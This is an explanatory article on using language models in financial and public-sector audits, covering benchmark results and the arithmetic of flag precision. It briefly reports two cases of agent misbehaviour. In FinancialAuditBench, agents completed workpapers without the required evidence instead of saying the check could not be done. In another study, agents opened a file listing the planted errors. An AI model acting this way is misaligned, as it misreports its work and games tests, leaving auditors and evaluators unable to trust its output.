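# Language models as auditors of institutions and the risks of automated oversight

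## What an audit does and where language models enter it

An audit is an independent check of the claims an organization makes about itself. People who lend to a company, buy its shares or pay taxes to a government have an interest in what happens to the money, but almost none of them can check for themselves. They rely on a third party, the auditor, to compare the claims of the organization being examined, the *auditee*, with evidence and report a conclusion. The conclusion is of little use without the auditor's *independence*, which means that neither the auditee nor anyone else with a stake in the result can sway the auditor's judgement. Independence is hard to secure because a company usually pays the firm that audits it.

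Audit firms, regulators and government audit offices have begun to use large language models for parts of this work. These models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of text and can summarize, compare and answer questions about documents. The stage of the audit determines how much they can help and what damage they can do.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer reports sales of €80 million for the year. The auditors start with a risk assessment, because they cannot check everything with equal care. They decide how large an error or fraud would have to be to change a reader's decisions, and work out where the accounts are most likely to contain one that large, which is called a *material misstatement*. The sales director earns a bonus based on the year's sales, and so has a motive to book January's deliveries in December.

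The auditors then test invoices from the last weeks of December by comparing each one with its delivery note. One invoice, for €900,000, is dated 29 December, but the lorry left on 4 January. This mismatch makes the invoice a *flag*, an item that a test marks as possibly wrong and worth investigating.

The auditors then investigate whether the flag points to a real problem. If the contract transfers the goods to the buyer once they are packed in the warehouse, December may well be the right month, and the flag was a *false positive*, meaning it had an innocent explanation. If the contract has no such clause, the sale belongs to the next year, and the auditors look for others like it. A fake invoice backed by a fake delivery note would have passed the test. That would be a *false negative*, a real problem that nobody flagged. Throughout the audit, the auditors have a duty of *professional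 skepticism*, which requires them to question evidence and follow up anything that does not fit, so they cannot rely on the sales director's word alone.

A more senior auditor then reviews the file, checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and may send the team back for more evidence. The audit ends with the opinion, a short statement on whether the accounts give a fair picture in all material respects. Outside readers see the opinion but not the work behind it, so they cannot tell if someone dropped a flag too early.

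Auditors already use software in most of these stages. *Study on the Potential Utilization of Generative AI in Audit Practices* (Noma, 2025) reports a survey by the international forum of audit regulators, in which 88% of member regulators said that in 2024 they often saw automated tools used to test journal entries, the individual bookings in a company's ledger. The figure was 55% for risk assessment and 43% for tests of internal controls, the auditee's own safeguards against error. The survey counts automated tools of all kinds, most of them older than language models. Its percentages are shares of regulators, so they don't measure what share of audits used the tools.

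### Four kinds of audit

The manufacturer's audit is a financial audit, which checks whether accounts are true. Public audit offices have a wider job. Every year the Netherlands Court of Audit asks whether each ministry received, spent and accounted for its money by the rules, whether it managed its own operations properly, and whether its policies had the results it wanted (*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2023*, 2024). A performance audit addresses the last question by examining a policy, and it can find fault with spending that broke no rule.

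A compliance inspection is narrower, because an inspector visits one business and checks whether it follows one set of rules. Dutch law, for example, requires heavy energy users to take certain energy-saving measures, and the responsible minister wanted every such business inspected once every four years. That would take 22,500 checks a year, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *High ambitions, unknown results* (2024); inspectors made 9,400 in 2023. Internal auditors work for the organization they audit and report to its leadership. They have less independence than outsiders but much better access. According to a 2025 account that Noma summarizes, internal auditors at the German energy company Uniper use ChatGPT to prepare, conduct and write up audits.

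These differences affect how far anyone can trust a model with the work. An auditor can score a model on whether a lorry left before New Year, because that question has a definite answer. It is harder even to define a model's error rate on whether a subsidy was an efficient use of public money, because people have to choose and defend the standard for efficiency.

### From samples to every record

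For a long time auditors tested samples because a person had to pull each invoice out of a file. A random sample can show how common an ordinary error is, but it often misses rare ones. If 5 of 10,000 invoices are fake and the auditor draws 100 at random, each fake has a 1% chance of being drawn, and the chance that the sample misses all five is about 0.99⁵, or 95%. Auditors partly compensate by sampling where they see the most risk, as with the December invoices.

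With digital ledgers, software can test every record. Auditors call this *audit data analytics*, the use of software to look for patterns and anomalies in an auditee's data, often in all of it. The five fakes are now certain to be among the records tested, but the software will also flag more honest invoices. If 2% of honest invoices break the rule that the software applies, it flags about two of them in a sample of 100 and about 200 in the full set. A test that caught all five fakes would then have a *precision*, the share of flags that point to a real problem, of only 5 in 205. Precision is this low because the *base rate*, the share of all items that are really wrong, is tiny. The audit budget does not grow with the number of flags, so auditors must choose which ones to pursue, as Li points out in a review of the research, *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’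 data analytics journey*.

An audit of "every record" covers only the records that the auditee keeps and hands over. Li warns that a very large dataset can create the illusion that nothing is missing, and cites psychological research in which extra information raised people's confidence more than their accuracy.

Older analytics work best on structured data, meaning numbers and dates in fixed fields. They can detect a six-day gap between an invoice and a delivery note, but they cannot read the contract clause that permits it. A language model can process the contract, the scanned invoice and the e-mails about the order together, at little cost per document. This brings software into the investigation stage, where until recently people did nearly all the reading. The model also gives its reasons in prose, which a reviewer can follow and dispute, though a fluent reason may still be wrong.

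Some evidence suggests that text of this kind changes what auditors conclude. In an experiment by Holt and Loraas, described by Li, auditors who received unstructured data such as text rated risks higher and were more willing to write down the value of stock than auditors who received structured data. The participants could not choose their material, though, and Li suspects that auditors who dislike ambiguity would avoid such data if they could. Extra material can also make auditors' judgments worse. In an older experiment by Hackenbrack, irrelevant evidence made their assessments of fraud risk less extreme, which is a reason to be careful about feeding a whole mailbox into a model just because it is easy.

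### What audit offices do with the models now

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's spending, uses language models in its regular work. Emanuele Fossati, who leads its AI strategy, describes several uses in the ECA Journal (2026). Audit teams use models to sort lists of thousands of EU-financed projects by their written descriptions, often in several languages, before they draw a sample. Auditors also used AI to find which of their past recommendations appeared in new legislative proposals. Reading all the drafts by hand would have taken weeks, but the first comparison with AI took less than 48 hours, and auditors then verified the evidence.

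The same office is piloting a *language-model agent*, a model that carries out a task over several steps using tools and documents. The agent works through the questions in an audit programme for public procurement. Staff had to write down professional knowledge that experienced auditors think too obvious to mention, then reword the questions repeatedly until the answers met their expectations. Fossati calls the early results impressive for their consistency and correctness, but this is the office's assessment of its own pilot.

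Most public audit offices in Europe have not come this far. Alvar Nõuakas of Estonia's National Audit Office reports on a survey of their chief information officers in the same issue of the ECA Journal. Only 20% of the institutions had built AI into their audit workflows, and more than half had plans but had not started. Confidentiality is a large part of the reason, because many commercial models run on servers outside the auditor's control. At least five offices avoid this problem by running freely downloadable models on their own secure systems. Elsewhere, the US housing department has a tool for reviewing grants, and the UK's audit regulator has issued guidance on generative AI.

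A performance audit from the Netherlands shows in more detail what such help can and cannot do. It concerns the energy-saving rules already mentioned, which require large users to take every measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also subsidizes energy saving through at least 17 grant and tax schemes, which cost at least €1.2 billion in 2024. The Court of Audit wanted to know whether businesses were receiving public money for measures they had to take anyway. In *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap*, five of its auditors, Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues (2026), write that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map the overlap.

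The calculation appears in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026). The auditors interviewed the ministries and agencies behind the schemes and found four in which overlap had certainly occurred. For an upper estimate, they added up all the money these schemes had promised for obligatory measures on the official list. For a lower estimate, they counted only the money that went to businesses known to fall under the obligation, identified by company number and address. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) gives a range for 2023 of €9.6 million to €51.4 million, which is below 5% of the €1.1 billion total even at the upper end.

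The top of that range is more than five times the bottom because the records were incomplete. Sports clubs, for example, could use insulation grants for cavity walls, which were compulsory, or for floors, which were not, and the grant data did not distinguish the two. The ministry also had no full list of the businesses under the obligation, as only 44% had filed the compulsory report in 2023 that would have identified them. A better model would not have narrowed the range much, because none of the auditors' documents contained the missing facts.

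Where a scheme's rules already excluded measures required by law, the auditors did not check whether individual payments followed those rules. The Netherlands Court of Audit explains that, with thousands of recipients, this would have taken too much labour. A language model might have made more difference here, because it could make such a check feasible if the grant files describe the measures in enough detail. The court also gave the government a draft to respond to before publication, and the cabinet accepted the recommendation to stop subsidizing what the law already requires.

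### When checking goes wrong

The question of whether more checking improves institutions predates this software. The accounting scholar Michael Power addressed it in the 1990s in *The Audit Society*, a book about the spread of formal auditing into more and more of public life. Power doubted that a society could run on checking alone, and wrote that "constant vigilance is somehow autodestructive."

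The book describes two extreme forms of audit failure, which Koreff, Weisner and Sutton (2021) restate in *Data Analytics (Ab)Use in Healthcare Fraud Audits*. In one, the audit becomes detached from the auditee's purpose and is run to meet its own goals. In the other, the auditee treats the audit as its main reference point and reorganizes itself around being auditable. A school that teaches only what inspectors measure is partway to the second extreme.

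Power thought neither form would occur in its pure state. Koreff and colleagues believe they found both, nearly pure, in American health care. Since 2011 the US government has used a data-analytic system to search for signs of fraud in claims to Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The researchers held 40 interviews, almost all with staff of health-care providers that had gone through a fraud audit, and concluded that auditors treated departures from the statistical norm as evidence of fraud. Official reports to Congress focused on the return on investment and left out how the audits affected patients' access to care, which fits Power's first form. The second form appeared as pressure on providers to look normal, which is hardest on specialists because their patients are unusual. The interviewees had reason to resent the audits, and their testimony cannot establish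 how many of the flags were wrong. It is good evidence of how people experience being audited by such a system and what they are likely to change in response.

Cost used to limit both kinds of failure, because someone had to pay for every extra check. Language models loosen that limit, and research on audit data analytics points to three hazards that grow as it loosens. A tool that examines everything can raise more flags than anyone has time to investigate, most of them false alarms. Reviewers can rely on a tool too much, accepting its output without the checking that its error rate calls for (*over-reliance*), or too little, giving sound advice less weight because it comes from a machine (*algorithm aversion*). Auditees may also change their behaviour or their records to suit the check (*adaptation*).

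## Testing whether a model can find misstatements and fraud

Before an audit office relies on a model, it needs to know how many real problems the model misses and how many legitimate items it flags. Measuring either requires files for which somebody already knows the right answers. Such files are scarce because nobody can list every error in a real company's books. Researchers have instead planted errors in accounts, treated the output of older software as the truth, or collected cases in which a regulator acted against fraud, and a model's score means something different under each method.

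### Journal entries

Auditors usually check journal entries with fixed rules that pick out, for example, very large amounts or weekend bookings. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would raise fewer false positives than these rules.

Their main test used 5,000 entries from an invented ledger, including 50 planted anomalies. They tried five small open models with 2 to 22 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They compared these with the rules and with Isolation Forest, a statistical detector from 2008. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an entry as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

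| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 78 | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | 49 | 685 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |

The precision column is calculated from the two columns of counts. The paper gives higher figures, such as 53% for the rules, because it averages the share of flagged entries that were correctly flagged with the share of unflagged entries that were correctly left unflagged. The second share is close to 100% for every method, so the average overstates every method's precision.

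Mistral 8B raised 12 false positives and the rule-based tests raised 942, but the design of the test may explain much of the difference. The researchers gave the models five warning signs, such as late booking or work outside office hours, marked which signs each entry showed, and instructed them to flag an entry only if it showed at least two, so the models did not have to work out what an anomaly looks like. A one-line formula could apply the same threshold. The rule-based tests flagged entries with a single sign, so requiring two might have removed many of their false positives without a language model.

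The six models also disagreed with each other, with false positives ranging from 12 to 711. All had the same instruction and the same signs, so they would have flagged the same entries if they had applied the instruction correctly. The study does not include a score for the formula alone, which would have shown which models followed it.

Another weakness of the invented ledger is that it contains no type of fraud that the rules don't already cover. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) simulated a trader in garden tools with about 51,000 transactions. They planted all 573 anomalies among entries that the rules had already picked out, so the rules could not miss any of them.

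Kadir and colleagues also used an anonymized ledger from a real company. Nobody knew which of its entries were wrong, so they treated the output of rule-based tests as the truth. A high score on this ledger means a model agrees with the rules. If a model had found a fraud that the rules missed, the researchers would have counted it as a false positive.

### Whether the model detects anything itself

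The researchers ran an ablation on the real ledger, removing Isolation Forest's verdict on each entry to see how much it contributed. The model normally received each entry with that verdict and statistics about the whole ledger. The rules had labelled 329 of the 5,000 entries as anomalies.

| Method | Found, with verdict | False positives, with verdict | Found, without verdict | False positives, without verdict |
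|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 256 | 32 | 311 | 1,973 |
| Gemma 2B | 323 | 740 | 259 | 543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 | 1,369 | 267 | 1,232 |

Isolation Forest alone found 315 anomalies and raised 719 false positives. Gemma 2B came very close to both numbers when it had the verdicts, which is what one would expect from a model that mostly restates them. Gemma 7B did something more useful. It raised only 32 false positives, so it must have rejected at least 687 of the detector's 719. It could not do this alone, however, and without the verdicts it raised 1,973. (The counts for that run add up to 5,300 entries instead of 5,000, so the comparison is not exact.)

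Kadir and colleagues conclude that the older detector is crucial for precision. In their results, this holds for Gemma 7B, but the other two models raised somewhat fewer false positives without it. The totals also cannot prove that Gemma 2B copied the detector, because two lists of similar length can contain different entries. To find out, a tester would have to compare the lists entry by entry and check what the model does when the detector is wrong.

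When the researchers also removed the ledger statistics, Gemma 2B found only 23 of the 329 anomalies. A model that sees one entry at a time has no information about what is normal for the company.

### Errors in financial statements

In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on whole financial statements and asked them to do more than flag errors. The researchers took 371 balance sheets, income statements and cash-flow statements from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Companies keep their transactions confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4 invent transactions that add up to each line of a statement. GPT-4 then planted errors by deleting a row, changing a number, adding a plausible row or moving a row to the wrong category, such as listing unpaid bills as an asset.

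GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had to judge whether each statement was correct, identify the type of error and its row, explain the problem, support the finding with an accounting standard, and correct the table. Both models identified every correct and every incorrect statement. Results were worse on the later steps. With one error per statement, GPT-4 named the right type 90% of the time and the right row 74% of the time. The correct accounting standard ranked first in only 26% of cases and in the top five in 52%. GPT-4 completed every step in about 4% of cases, or 3% when a statement had several errors.

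The 4% is partly due to strict scoring, since the corrected table had to match the answer key almost word for word. The 26% is more worrying in practice, because an auditor who tells a company that its accounts are wrong has to show which rule they break.

The perfect result on the first step is weak evidence of performance in real audits. The invented transactions are few and add up exactly apart from the planted errors, so any mismatch reveals an error. A real ledger is far longer and contains many timing differences and corrections. GPT-4 also planted the errors and wrote most of the answer key before being tested, although people checked its work. Both models are now several generations old.

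### Fraud cases from a regulator

Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built *AuditFraudBench* from 84 real fraud cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, had acted over false or misleading accounts. They matched the cases with the companies' filings and tested GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1, two versions of DeepSeek-V4, and Qwen models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

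In the first task, the models saw a company's original and corrected figures and judged whether management had explained the change correctly. Every model scored 97% or 100% on the 34 items. But management's explanation was wrong in all 34, so a program that always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. The models' reasons were much weaker than their verdicts. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected MQ Associates' explanation because it covered the wrong years, but missed the actual problem, which was that the company had set aside too little for bills it would not collect in full.

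The second task used 294 misleading passages from company reports. GPT-5.5 recognized 4.1% of them as misleading, and the best model, the larger Qwen with reasoning, recognized 24.5%. One passage, from the newspaper company Tribune, reports a 2% rise in revenue and lists the divisions behind it, but omits that two Tribune newspapers were inflating their circulation figures. The DeepSeek model found nothing wrong with it. Liu and colleagues call this kind of error "omission blindness", in which a model checks a passage for false claims but does not consider what the passage should have disclosed.

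That describes the errors well, but the task gave the models little chance to avoid them. They saw only the passage, whereas the people who labelled it had the enforcement record. A human auditor given only the Tribune passage would probably have accepted it too. Some of the correct answers were also of doubtful use. Premier Financial Bancorp had hidden loan losses, partly with fictitious loans. GPT-5.5 called its passage misleading because the bank reported less in total assets than in loans, which would have led an investigator to look for a typing error instead of the hidden losses.

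In the third task, the models read a description of the misconduct and assigned it to one of five categories. GPT-5.5 did best with 52%, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 37%. Both GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model wrongly put the Tribune case under badly timed revenue. The case description and the category's definition both mentioned "fictitious sales", but Tribune's were used to inflate circulation figures.

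Larger models were not reliably better. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen recognized 5.8% of the misleading passages and the smaller one 4.1%, but the larger one did worse at sorting fraud into categories (43% against 51%). Liu and colleagues conclude that these tasks need specialized accounting knowledge, which a model does not gain from scale alone. For the misleading passages, a simpler explanation is that no model can recover a fact missing from its input. Reasoning raised the larger Qwen's score on these passages to 24.5%, but the test had no honest passages, so the model may have become better at recognizing deception or just more likely to call any passage misleading.

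### Why test scores can mislead

A list of enforcement cases contains only fraud that somebody caught. Suppose 100 companies have misstated their accounts and regulators have caught 40 of them. A model that finds 30 of those 40 appears to detect 75% of misstatements, but if it finds only 6 of the other 60, its true rate is 36%. The gap could be this large because researchers train and test models on the kinds of fraud that regulators already know how to find. The false positive count is also unreliable, since some of the companies counted as false positives may have misstated their accounts without being caught.

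In *Financial misstatement detection* (2021), Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues measured part of this effect with older text-analysis software. They used 32,443 annual reports of US companies, about 1% of them misstated. Misstatements take two to three years on average to be discovered, so the researchers relabelled misstated training reports as clean if the misstatement was still unknown at the time of the simulated test. Almost 40% of the misstated examples changed label, and the performance of the text-based software fell sharply. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) proposes treating reports without a known misstatement as unlabelled instead of clean during training.

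Planted errors avoid the problem of uncaught fraud, but they tend to be too easy to find. Someone who changes one number in a file leaves other records that contradict it, whereas a fraudster also forges supporting records such as the delivery note. The best direct comparisons come from outside accounting. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of twelve models on code for designing computer chips, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a wider gap for database queries. Checks that relied on a model's judgement stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, while the full checking system stopped only 44% of a model's own wrong answers.

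A single score can also hide that a tool finds only one kind of planted error. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, planted five types of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies. On the largest ledger, three statistical detectors got about 98 of their first 100 flags right, but at least 95 of those hits were bookings to an account the company had never used before. An auditor who checked those flags would have learned almost nothing about the other four types of anomaly.

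A model can also score well on these tests by remembering companies instead of analyzing their reports. Zavitsanos and colleagues found that software given only a company's name predicted misstatements almost as well as software given the text of its report. Companies often misstate their accounts for several years in a row, so the software had learned to recognize repeat offenders. A language model may also have read the regulator's announcement of the fraud during training. Removing names only partly solves the problem. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), which concerns financial forecasting, other details can still trigger the model's memory, and only data from after its training is certain to avoid this. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that removing names and numbers can do more harm than the bias it is meant to correct, because it also removes useful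 information.

Finally, a tool's precision depends on how common misstatements are in the test set. Zavitsanos and colleagues list many earlier studies that tested on equal numbers of misstated and honest reports. A tool that flags 90% of misstated reports and 10% of honest ones has a precision of 90% on such a set, but only about 8% when 1% of reports are misstated. Wang and colleagues' collection is even less realistic, with five incorrect statements for every correct one.

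### Results for models of late 2026

The strongest recent models do much better on ordinary audit work, but they are not yet consistent. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on audits of six synthetic companies, with an average of 179 files per company. An agent had to complete workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. It passed only if the workpaper met every criterion set by accountants, about ten on average.

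Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of the time, but it passed all eight attempts on only 44% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 44% of the time at medium effort and 71% at its maximum setting, which cost $8.27 per workpaper instead of $2.96. A test result therefore applies only to the model and setting tested. Most failures were partial, since even the weakest model met 86% of the individual criteria.

The type of work made a larger difference than the choice of model. Averaged over all eleven models, the pass rate was 95% for checking that a list of journal entries was complete, and 17% for testing journal entries for signs of risk, the task closest to *AuditCopilot*. For revenue it was 8%. When required evidence was missing, agents repeatedly filled in the workpaper with whatever they had instead of reporting that they could not do the check. These tasks measure whether an agent can carry out a prescribed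 procedure, not whether it would notice a fraud that the procedure was not designed to find.

A newer model also has to beat good conventional software to be worth using. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in synthetic Brazilian tax filings and adjusted the related records to match, which makes the errors harder to spot. They added up the expected fines for missed errors and the cost of chasing false positives. When they added an agent to a strong set of rules, it found 9 more real errors and raised 123 more false positives. Using the model only to transcribe scanned pages, and letting the rules check the result, cost less than the combined system in 54 of 60 simulated companies and more in none. The researchers call these results exploratory because one of their quality checks failed.

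The researchers' first experiment was flawed because the agents could open a file that listed the types of planted error. The agents had opened it in most of the runs that the researchers later examined.

### A test on the organization's own files

An organization can avoid several of these pitfalls by testing on its own past audits. A model is unlikely to have been trained on the confidential files, and the auditors know how their investigations ended. The following procedure combines real problems from those audits with planted ones, because each makes up for a weakness of the other.

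1. Choose a task with a definite answer, and write down what counts as a hit before running anything. When Pierpoint (2025), in *Testing Gen AI platforms*, asked three chatbots how large an error would matter in the accounts of a fictional retailer, one based its figure on profit and another on revenue. No answer key can settle a choice like that.
2. Collect closed files in their natural proportions, including problems that came to light years later. Have experienced auditors fully investigate a random sample of the files that nobody ever flagged. This gives an estimate of how much the old audits missed.
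3. Plant errors of several types in copies of clean files, and change the supporting documents to match. Include omissions, such as a missing contract. Someone who did not write the model's instructions should do the planting, and the answer key should be on a system that the model cannot reach.
4. Run the existing rules and statistical detectors on the same files. Run the model both with and without their output, and compare the flags item by item.
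5. Repeat each run several times with the same model version and settings, and record how often the answer changes.
6. Count misses and false positives separately for each type of error, and keep real and planted errors apart. Investigate each apparent false positive before counting it as one, and check that the model's reason for a correct flag would lead an investigator to the problem.
7. Report the uncertainty. If a model finds 18 of 20 real misstatements, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it raises no false positives on 300 clean files, the true rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 false flags in a ledger of 100,000 entries.
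8. Repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model or the organization changes its instructions, with some files that nobody has used for testing before.

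## Setting how many flags the system raises

An audit office can measure two rates by testing its tool on files with known answers. The *detection rate* is the share of real problems that the tool flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent items that it flags. The office also needs the base rate to calculate the tool's precision from these two rates.

### From error rates to precision

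Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 0.01%. The tool catches 90% of the fraudulent entries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. If each flag takes half an hour to check, the investigators need about 5,000 hours, or 56 hours for every fraud they find.

With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

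precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When fraud is rare, this is close to *b* × *d*/*f*, which here is 0.01% × 90, or 0.9%. Improvement has to come mainly from lowering the false-positive rate. Halving that rate would almost double the precision, while a perfect detection rate would raise it only to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or 90 false flags in the whole ledger.

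### Moving the threshold

Many tools give each item a score and flag the items above a threshold, which the office can adjust. The rates in this table are invented, but any tool that is better than chance but imperfect involves the same kind of trade-off.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Frauds found (of 100) | False flags | Precision | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 5% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 25,000 |
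| Medium | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 5,000 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 535 |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% | 70 |

Moving from the medium to the strict threshold saves about 4,500 hours and lets 20 more frauds through. A precision target is not enough to decide whether that is a good trade, because the very strict threshold has the highest precision but misses 60 frauds. Auditors also have their own reasons to prefer a loose threshold. Li points out that missing a problem threatens an auditor's reputation more directly than raising a false alarm does, and can lead to a lawsuit.

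### When a flag is worth investigating

The choice depends on what each outcome costs. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is real, *L* the loss that an investigation avoids if it is, *c* the cost of investigating, and *H* the harm to an innocent auditee. The office pays *c* in every case, gains *L* with probability *p*, and causes *H* with probability 1 − *p*. Investigating is worthwhile on average when:

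*pL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*

Solving for *p* gives a break-even precision of (*c* + *H*) / (*L* + *H*).

Suppose that catching a fraud saves $50,000, an investigation costs $40 and a false alarm harms nobody. The average flag at the medium threshold is then worth 0.9% of $50,000, or about $450, so it is well worth investigating even though 99% of such flags are false. Now suppose each false alarm costs an innocent supplier $500, perhaps because the office holds up a payment while it checks. The break-even precision rises to 1.07%, above the medium threshold's 0.9%, so the average flag is no longer worth investigating. The office can easily leave *H* out of the calculation, because it pays for the investigation but the supplier pays for the delay.

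*L* is also easy to overstate, because it is the loss avoided, not the amount stolen. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's agency against money laundering, runs a programme that helps victims of online fraud recover their money. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts the amount reported to the programme at $362.6 million. FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million of this and returned $95.5 million, or 26% of the amount reported. If an auditor recovered the same share of a $50,000 fraud, *L* would be about $13,000 and the break-even precision about 4%. But catching a fraudster early may prevent later thefts, which would increase *L*.

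The rule applies to each flag separately, and flags can meet it on average even if many of them fail it. The medium threshold raises 9,019 flags that the strict one does not, and only 20 of these, or 0.2%, are real. The 9,019 extra flags are worth an average of about $111 each, which covers the $40. The extra flags at the loose threshold are worth only $10 each. The medium threshold is therefore the best of the four if false alarms are harmless, and the strict one is best if each false alarm does $500 of harm.

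| Threshold | Net gain if *H* = $0 | Net gain if *H* = $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | $2.9 million | −$22.1 million |
| Medium | $4.1 million | −$0.9 million |
| Strict | $3.5 million | $3.0 million |
| Very strict | $2.0 million | $1.9 million |

Published results seldom allow this comparison. The US tax authority, the IRS, selected about 7.5 million tax returns with its identity-theft filters in 2024 and 2025 and stopped $7 billion in fraudulent refunds, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS stops billions in identity theft refunds but needs data earlier*. If all of that money came from the selected returns, the average flag saved about $930. We can't tell from this average whether flagging the least suspicious million returns saved enough to justify the trouble it caused the taxpayers who filed them.

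### Why the base rate is uncertain

In the example with *H* at $500, the medium threshold would be worth using if the ledger contained just over 120 frauds instead of 100. No auditor knows the number that precisely, because undiscovered frauds can't be counted.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published its first government-wide estimate of fraud losses in *Fraud Risk Management* (2024). It estimated annual losses of $233 billion to $521 billion, or 3% to 7% of average federal obligations in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. GAO combined data on fraud established in court, potential fraud detected by agencies, and undetected potential fraud, which is the hardest to estimate. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total (Concord Coalition, *New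 GAO Report Provides First-Ever Estimate of Government-Wide Fraud*). About 90% of the results fell within the published range.

That 90% depends on the ranges GAO chose for the inputs, and GAO acknowledges that its approach is sensitive to assumptions. The White House budget office disagreed with the estimate. The Center Square, a news service, reports that the Biden administration called it "not plausible", while the Trump administration now says fraud costs taxpayers hundreds of billions a year.

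The 2024 estimate left out fraud against the tax system. *Tax Fraud* (GAO, September 2026) puts this fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, about 2% to 6% of the tax owed. *GAO Just Nearly Doubled the Federal Fraud Bill*, in the newsletter GovIntegrity (2026), adds the two ranges to get $349 billion to $825 billion, and notes that the studies cover different years and use different models. Adding the ends of the ranges also makes the total range too wide, unless both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

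An auditor cannot put these percentages directly into the precision formula. GAO warns against applying its 3% to 7% to a single agency or programme, because the risk varies so much. For pandemic unemployment insurance, *U.S. GAO's Fraud Estimates* (Donovan, Dunahoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a GAO estimate of 10% to 15% of benefits, or $100 billion to $135 billion. The percentages are also shares of money, while the formula uses a share of items. If 5% of a programme's money goes to fraud and the average fraudulent claim is ten times as large as an honest one, only about 0.5% of the claims are fraudulent.

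In practice, the office can apply the rule to a low and a high guess of the base rate. With 30, 100 or 300 frauds in the example ledger, the medium threshold has a precision of 0.3%, 0.9% or 2.6%. If false alarms are harmless, all three exceed the break-even of 0.08%, so the office can go ahead without a better estimate. If *H* is $500, the break-even is higher and only the highest guess gives enough precision, so it is worth paying to measure the base rate first.

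### When missed reports are the only ones punished

The calculation so far assumes that whoever sets the threshold wants to weigh both kinds of error. To help control money laundering, US banks must send FinCEN a *suspicious activity report* when a transaction looks suspicious to them, and the government investigates these flags. The government can fine a bank for failing to report, but not for reporting an innocent customer. One false report concerned Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

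*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), by the economist Előd Takáts, models the result. A bank pays to monitor a transaction and receives a worrying or reassuring signal, which can be wrong. The bank then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong its suspicion was, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

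A bank will report even a transaction that looks legitimate if the expected fine for not reporting it exceeds the cost of a report. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal of whether a transaction is laundering is right 90% of the time. Of the 899,920 transactions that the signal marks as legitimate, 10 are laundering. If the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases, the expected fine for not reporting one of these transactions is about 1/900,000 of the full fine. If a report costs $40, a fine above $36 million per uncovered case makes it cheaper for the bank to report everything.

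The government then learns nothing from the reports. The detection rate and the false-positive rate are both 100%, so the precision formula gives the base rate. In Takáts's model, higher fines at first increase the number of prosecutions, because banks start to monitor and report what worries them. If fines rise past a certain point, prosecutions fall back to their original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the banks have paid for monitoring and paperwork.

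Takáts proposes lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks with a good reporting record, or a fee for each report. The fee makes banks consider that each extra report makes the others less informative, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Counterintuitively, Takáts also finds that fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful, because the government then investigates more and a bank that doesn't report is already more likely to get caught.

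Takáts's model also applies to language models that draft reports, although he wrote long before they existed. He warned that technology would make reporting cheaper and so encourage banks to report too much. In the example, cutting the cost of a report from $40 to $4 lowers the critical fine from $36 million to $3.6 million, so an unchanged fine that once encouraged careful reporting could become excessive. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance software, expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports.

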